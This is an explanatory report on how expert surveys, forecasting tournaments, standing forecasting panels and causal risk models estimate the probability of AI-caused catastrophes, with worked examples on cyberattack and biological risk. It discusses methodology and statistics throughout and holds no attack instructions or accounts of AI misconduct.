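One way to test a set of probabilities without waiting for 2030 is to combine them. If 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is

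1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

A more complete calculation puts the chance of at least one catastrophe under business as usual even higher, at about 94 per cent. It uses the values that Saeri and colleagues report for the seven risks above 10 per cent, and assigns 10 per cent to another 11 risks and 5 per cent to the remaining six. The same calculation for the scenario with mitigations gives about 81 per cent.

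Most of the panel probably does not think a catastrophe by 2030 is nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from the figures, because they did not ask for the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Asking the experts for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 would have shown what they thought. Without that answer, the figures can be reconciled with a more moderate view in several ways.

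The first is dependence. If the risks always materialised together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent. But dependence does not change the expected number of risks that become catastrophic, which is at least 18 × 0.1 = 1.8. For the chance of any catastrophe to be as low as 21.5 per cent, an average of more than eight of the 18 risks would have to become catastrophic whenever any did.

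This is less surprising given that the categories overlap. Suppose AI companies race to release a model, regulators fail to stop them, and someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills two million people. This event could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. Saeri and colleagues say that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

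The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. One expert doubted that practical measures could keep losses from AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years, losses at that rate would reach $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe, without any single event that would ordinarily be called one. For infrastructure, the scale gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophic harm, which, taken literally, describes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm AI systems cause or only the extra harm compared with a world without them, and people who answered this differently were estimating different quantities.

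Averages can also hide disagreement between experts. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts give each of the 18 risks a 2 per cent chance and the other 20 give each a 42 per cent chance. The average is 10 per cent for every risk, although four-fifths of the experts said 2 per cent. If the risks are independent, someone in the larger group would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 30 per cent, and someone in the smaller group would think it practically certain. The average of their answers is about 44 per cent, far below the 85 per cent that comes from combining the 10 per cent averages. The real panel is more complicated still, because different people rated different risks and there may be no expert who holds all 24 views.

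Finally, the response format may have raised the estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among a set of categories tend towards equal shares. An expert with no idea might give each of the five levels 20 per cent, which is close to the panel's highest figures for catastrophe. A chance of one in 10,000 is also awkward to express by distributing 100 points. This could help explain why the panel gave even exposure to toxic content more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations in place. One expert who commented on that risk called a catastrophic outcome "unlikely" and gave it only a small probability.

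The published averages do not show how much each of these explanations contributes, but the team has released its data, so other researchers can calculate medians and check how each expert's answers relate to one another. For comparison, estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though for a far more extreme event that kills around 800 million people.

News reports have already simplified the result. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years, but the study contains no such overall estimate. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT AI Risk Initiative web page about the study, states in its first headline that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, though the text below attributes the figure to the experts.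 Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance as intolerable, a comparison that makes sense only if the figure is a calibrated probability.

### How wording changes the answer

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the researchers' average estimate was an 18.3 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent.

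The median doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average rose far less, from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the 2023 round. Round numbers probably explain part of the difference. Many people answer such questions with 1, 5 or 10 per cent, so a small change in opinion, or in who replies, can move the median from one popular answer to the next. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* offers much the same explanation for why two versions of an extinction question produced medians of 5 and 10 per cent in a single survey.

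Other changes in wording matter more, or surprisingly little:

- **What counts as a bad outcome.** Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about the long-term effects of machines with human-level abilities. The experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. An outcome can be bad without coming anywhere near extinction.
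- **The period.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an average of 14.4 per cent for extinction risk within 100 years, from the same 2023 survey that produced 16.2 per cent without a time limit. Either researchers expect nearly all of the risk to fall within this century, or they paid little attention to the limit.
- **Tasks or occupations.** In the latest round, researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 56 years is hard to explain as a belief about technology, and the survey team is not sure what causes it.
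- **Open or closed questions.** Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. This does not contradict the AI Impacts figures. A person may think that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the technology outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent could honestly choose either answer, because even that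 chance is a major risk.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a more basic objection to the AI Impacts survey, and declined to take part after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume machines will outperform humans.

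### Who chooses to reply

Dietterich's refusal shows that wording can also affect who responds. If researchers who find the questions alarmist tend to ignore the survey, those who don't find them alarmist will be overrepresented. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

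A low response rate biases the results only if those who reply think differently from those who don't, and nobody knows whether they do. The effect could be large. If the 90 per cent who did not reply would have given an average of 5 per cent on the extinction question, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. The survey team also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it drew its sample. These staff may know more about the newest models than other researchers, and they have more money at stake.

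The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI was an extreme case of self-selection. Before the event, its median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to who chose to attend, changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

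Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might not be the right group to ask. They know how models work, but the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic also depends on laboratory practice, and the chance of a long blackout on how engineers run the grid. The Delphi study let participants rate only the risks they knew about. This partly addresses the problem, but it may also have raised every estimate, since people tend to specialise in risks that worry them.

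### Rankings and remedies

These weaknesses affect rankings less than probabilities. If every expert exaggerates every risk by a similar factor, the order stays the same. The Delphi results therefore give some reason to examine weapons and dangerous capabilities before, say, overreliance on chatbots, which came 20th for severity. The order near the top means little, because the average severity of the first five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. When all 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 27 per cent of answers, and overreliance came eighth.

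The range of expert opinion is useful in its own right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), both from computer scientists. An official who saw only an average of 18 per cent would miss how little the experts agree. But a survey cannot show which of them is right, because none of them has a checkable record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

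Experts can agree on which measures would reduce a risk even when they disagree about how likely it is. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Depending on the risk, between 70 and 91 per cent agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For independent audits before a model's release, agreement ranged from 62 to 87 per cent. No more than 9 per cent of the specialists considered any one measure technically infeasible.

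Experts could give these answers without estimating a probability. Two experts can agree that incident reports would make an attack on a power grid less likely, even if one puts the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 and the other at one in five. A regulator can use that agreement without first settling who is right.

The questions made it easy to agree, though. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, but did not ask them to weigh the costs. A quarter of the 303 people targeted completed the survey. Industry made up 17 per cent of those targeted but 8 per cent of those who answered, so the people who would have to carry out the measures had little say. Experts agree less about measures with obvious drawbacks. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more research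 on AI safety, but respondents split almost evenly over whether AI development should go faster, slower or at its current pace.

Expert agreement that a measure works also does not show how much it reduces risk. Uuk and colleagues named specific measures but did not ask how much each would reduce a risk. The Delphi panel estimated a reduction, from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, but for a package of measures that each expert had to imagine. A regulator therefore cannot use either study to determine how much risk a particular safeguard would remove.

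## Forecasting tournaments and standing forecasting panels

Participants in a forecasting tournament make the same kind of judgement as survey respondents, but the organisers can later check some of the answers. Each question defines what would count as a yes and by what date. When the date comes, the organisers score every forecast against what happened, and the best forecasters often win money.

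Writing such questions is harder than it sounds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median estimate was an even chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A question about whether governments would "get tougher on AI" would have left each respondent to decide what counted.

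Tournaments also produce track records, which can be used to identify good forecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters tend to stay accurate from year to year, but they earned their records on short-term questions about world politics, while most questions about AI catastrophes in these studies have deadlines decades away.

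### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The best-known attempt to apply these methods to catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.

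The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, as its co-author Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. These were the median probabilities by 2100, with AI specialists as the experts for the two AI questions:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
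|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios were similar. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55 against 0.074 per cent). The experts were more pessimistic in general, and people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the gap on AI may therefore reflect general pessimism more than views about AI.

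Four months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is easier to understand if they were seeking support for their existing views, knowing that nobody would prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

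Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more practical reasons. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. He also said that others' notes were hasty and hard to follow, and that most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another thought such complicated subjects needed live conversation. The debate may not have been very good, so the failure to converge is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it first seems.

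The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction from AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who found the subject most pressing.

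Even the format of the answer can greatly change an estimate. In the organisers' separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in…") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because they either had settled views or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

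### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, and few people will wait until 2100 to be paid for correctly predicting that it won't happen. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, discusses how the organisers used reciprocal scoring to address this problem. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other participants would say. The organisers could score these predictions as soon as the tournament ended.

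In its pure form, the method scores two separate groups on how closely each matches the other's median answer. Neither group can see the other's answers, so the obvious strategy is for each to make the best estimate it can and expect the other to do the same. This gives both groups a reason to think hard about a question that won't be resolved in their lifetimes.

The method cannot correct a mistake that both groups share. If everyone overlooks the same danger, they all predict each other's error and receive top scores. The method can also reward people for setting their own views aside. Someone who believes the risk is 10 per cent but expects the others to say 1 per cent has an incentive to predict 1 per cent, even if 10 per cent is right. The 2022 tournament avoided part of this problem by asking forecasters for both their own estimates and their predictions of what others would say.

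People who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this skill goes together with accuracy about the world, that is a reason to favour the lower estimates. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, which gave an advantage to anyone whose own view lay near the median. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which also fits this explanation.

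### Why the two sides disagreed

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, who had very different views on AI and more time for each argument. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried participants, all specialists, put it at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

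The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Even one of the best was likely to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two sides. Both sides expected similar developments over the next few years but disagreed about what would follow.

The two groups were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years at 30 per cent and the worried group put it at 40 per cent, though "severe harm" also included large falls in population or well-being. Much of the dispute about this century therefore seems to concern how quickly AI could become powerful enough to do such damage, and how far to trust theoretical arguments about an event that has never happened. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, but three of them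 attributed this to the attention that policymakers had started to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

Better questions might still help. In another project, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their reasoning into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of the risk of extinction from AI. On average, the new questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The group was small and the measure only relative, but the result suggests that many public forecasts about AI concern events that would hardly affect anyone's view of the largest risks.

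### A standing panel and its ninth wave

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas a tournament records opinion at one moment. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel's make-up differs from that of the 2022 tournament, whose organisers recruited people because they worked on catastrophic risks.

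Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The institute's summary does not state how many people answered. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The definition of a catastrophe was nearly the same as in 2022: more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Forecasters considered two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were as follows:

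| Question | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25bn | $31bn |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35bn | $50bn |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46bn | $70bn |

According to the institute's summary, catastrophic risk is roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. This fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. The institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30 per cent with slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a larger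 share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share considered the main dangers unrelated to AI substantial in themselves.

The 10 per cent applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall estimate has to weight the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability. In the panel's first wave, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 per cent and the slow one 28 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for a moderate one. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies somewhere between the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 4 and 8 per cent.

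Those weights are less reliable than they look, because respondents were estimating what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is another forecast of other people's opinions. Someone certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23 per cent chance that everybody would. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The weights are also a year older than the Wave 9 forecasts.

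A range of 4 to 8 per cent is still well below the 12 per cent that AI specialists gave in 2022, even though AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people. A difference between two expert panels' estimates may therefore not reflect a change in the risk.

The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Across the panel's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and 49 per cent to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of experts gave AI a more than 81 per cent chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it a less than 30 per cent chance.

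### Smaller harms and the public's view

Wave 9 participants also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

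If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about 15 per cent for a major AI harm event by that year. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues gave a higher figure, about 21 per cent, for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, although a catastrophe on its scale meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel could count harm that builds up over several years, which explains part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. An official who read only one of the two studies would therefore form a very different view of the next five years from an official who read only the other.

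To assess democratic backsliding, the panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, would class as authoritarian in 2040. The current count is two, China and Russia. Without any assumption about AI, experts and superforecasters expected the count to stay roughly the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance of four or more and a 5 per cent chance of five or more. The classification covers a country's whole political system, so this question would miss AI-driven manipulation that swung one election but left the classification unchanged.

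Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of these questions. The public may have given a lower estimate for a harm event because it expects less of the technology. In an earlier wave, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the public.

### A conditional forecast of biological risk

The slow and rapid scenarios are a simple form of conditional forecasting, in which people estimate a risk assuming something else has happened. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses the method in more detail. For this study, the institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change with the abilities of large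 language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if LLMs reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. Over a decade, these rates imply about a 3 per cent and a 14 per cent chance, respectively, of at least one such epidemic. With compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger protection of the AI models themselves, the estimate fell back to about 0.4 per cent a year.

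This answer attaches a number to a specified package of measures, which the surveys of safeguards could not do. A developer controls only part of the package, because companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to do the screening.

Most of the specialists expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched them. Given that result, the specialists' answers, taken at face value, implied a risk of 1.5 per cent without the safeguards.

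The risk may not have risen fivefold, because people who think a condition is years away also imagine other changes happening by then. Someone who imagines an LLM as good as a team of virologists may picture the 2030s, with better laboratory equipment and many more people using AI for biology. When the milestone arrives early, those other changes have not yet happened. The figures show how much importance the specialists attached to the test before any LLM passed it, and the specialists might reasonably change their minds afterwards.

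### The record on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with outcomes for the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Participants underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

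The four surprises are less independent than they look, because all of them followed from rapid improvement in the same kind of model. A forecaster who missed the general trend was bound to miss all four. The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology.

The standing panel has repeated the mistake with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a later wave, in which the median forecast for 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was 14 per cent. AI systems reached 33 per cent. The developers' own forecasts, which the AI Office gathers, could be checked against results in the same way.

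Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

That is some reason to re-examine the cybercrime forecasts. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 per cent a year. If that growth continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031, above the experts' median forecast of $70 billion if AI progress is rapid. Three years is a short trend, and growth may slow as the total gets larger. Still, the panel expects AI to help criminals but forecasts slower growth than in recent years, and it would be useful to know why.

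### Does short-term accuracy carry over to rare harms?

In the 2022 data, the institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So far, then, a regulator cannot use these data to identify the people with the best short-term records and adopt their view of catastrophic risk.

This does not prove that skill fails to carry over, because there were only 38 questions, many were unrelated to AI, and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was small. Such a small gap would make even a real connection hard to detect. More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. Other forecasters with good records also disagree with the superforecasters. Commenters on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discuss Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group that gave a much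 higher estimate of AI risk, though the two groups did not answer quite the same question.

There is a good argument that errors in forecasting AI progress must affect estimates of harm. Anyone who thinks a dangerous ability is ten years away will give a low probability to its misuse next year. If the ability arrives early, that probability will have been too low, and better forecasting of capabilities would have corrected it. The argument applies less to estimates that already assume the ability exists.

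But a catastrophe also depends on things no benchmark covers, such as how many people want to cause one and whether they can do the practical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* is a rare test of forecasts about something closer to the harm itself. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills, and the institute collected predictions of the result. This time, superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology, although the people who had most underestimated AI on mathematics tests were also superforecasters.

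After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. In the earlier study, specialists expected a fivefold rise in risk from abilities such as a high score on a virology test, even though success in a real laboratory is much stronger evidence of danger. The two groups had different members and started from different points, but at least one of the multipliers is probably wrong.

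The range of forecasts of biological risk also narrowed notably once participants knew the trial's result and one another's estimates. Four months of argument in 2022 had not produced similar agreement on AI. Some of the later agreement may have been conformity, but these participants also had a new experimental result, which those in 2022 did not.

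## Causal models that put numbers on paths to harm

A causal model puts a number on each step in a chain of events, whereas a forecaster usually gives one number for the whole chain. This lets other people see where the model's total comes from and which step matters most. The Code of Practice calls for developers to do this kind of modelling but does not specify a method.

### Fault trees and event trees

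Engineers have two standard ways to lay out the steps. A fault tree starts with the outcome they want to avoid, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the safety systems that may or may not stop it, with each branch ending in a different outcome.

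The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. At an AND gate every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR gate one cause is enough. For two independent causes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that an intruder has a 20 per cent chance of getting into a company's network by tricking an employee and a 10 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw. The chance that at least one of these works is 28 per cent. If the intruder must then also run malicious code, and manages this half the time, the chance of a successful attack is 14 per cent. An event tree can continue from there. If the company fails to notice 40 per cent of successful attacks, and its backups then fail 30 per cent of the time, 12 per cent of successful attacks lead to a long shutdown. (All these figures are invented.)

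The first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The analysts broke a catastrophic reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The trees proved more useful for identifying which accidents deserved attention than for estimating how likely an accident was. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in early 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But the study had also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. In March 1979 an accident roughly of this kind, with a small leak and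 human error, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island.

Reactors suit this kind of analysis because engineers know the parts and can list most of the ways they fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published a version of the method for AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyber-attacks.

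The first step is to choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. For cyber-attacks, the team ranked actors on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states and took targets from official lists of critical infrastructure, which gave 560 possible combinations. The team narrowed these to nine scenarios by dropping unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favouring attacks that are already common or that AI seemed likely to help.

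In the second step, each scenario becomes a multiplication:

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success gets the most detailed treatment. The team divides it into the steps an attacker must complete, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI capabilities, but when experts have to estimate one listed route at a time, the total leaves out the unlisted routes. An expert who instead estimates how often a state's hackers get into a network by any route can draw on knowledge of the overall results, which include routes nobody has written down.

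The third step is to estimate the baseline risk, meaning the risk with little or no use of AI, from historical rates, case studies and incident reports. One specialist checks each model. To test this check, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with a good deal of data. For some of the numbers the models need, there is hardly any data, because attackers do not publish their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks on them.

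Next, the team chooses indicators, which are measurements of AI that experts can link to the risk. It mainly uses benchmarks, because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on a new model. Trials of how much AI helps people would give more direct evidence, but they cost more and go out of date quickly. The cyber models use Cybench, which consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five as markers of increasing capability.

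In the fifth step, experts estimate how each level of capability would change each factor. For example, given the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, they might estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model would complete a given step of an attack. No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success rate, so the whole method depends on these estimates.

The team collects expert estimates with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, then answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second set. The experts know who holds which view, so they lose some of the protection that anonymity offers in a classic Delphi study. For each factor, they give a three-point estimate (a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values) and state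 how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for, say, a 90 per cent interval.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It fits a distribution to each estimate, draws a random value for every factor, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. Each run uses one expert's answers for all the factors. The results show how widely the total harm could vary, given what the experts believe.

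### An invented example

Suppose that 100 criminals each attempt a certain attack twice a year, that 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of criminals to 120, the attempts each makes to three a year, and the success rate to 18 per cent, expected harm rises to $64.8 million a year.

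| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 | 15.5% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 | 34.5% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 18% | × 1.8 | 50% |
| Harm per success | $1m | $1m | × 1 | 0% |
| Expected annual harm | $20m | $64.8m | × 3.24 | 100% |

Although no factor doubles, together they more than triple the harm. Increases can also compound within a single factor. If an attack has three steps with success rates of 50, 50 and 40 per cent, the overall rate is 10 per cent. Raising each step's rate by ten percentage points brings the overall rate to 18 per cent.

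Dividing the uplift among the factors takes care because each change magnifies the others. Harm would rise by $4 million if only the number of actors changed, by $10 million if only attempts changed, and by $16 million if only the success rate changed. These add up to $30 million, but the actual increase is $44.8 million. Murray and colleagues therefore use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The success rate's share of the uplift is ln 1.8 / ln 3.24, or exactly half.

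The breakdown can help compare safeguards. A measure that brought the success rate back to 10 per cent would reduce expected harm to $36 million, whereas one that only kept the 20 extra criminals out would leave it at $54 million.

The example uses single figures, while the real method uses ranges. An expert may think that the most likely loss from a successful attack is $1 million but that it could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $7 million. For quantities like this, the team uses a distribution with the mean

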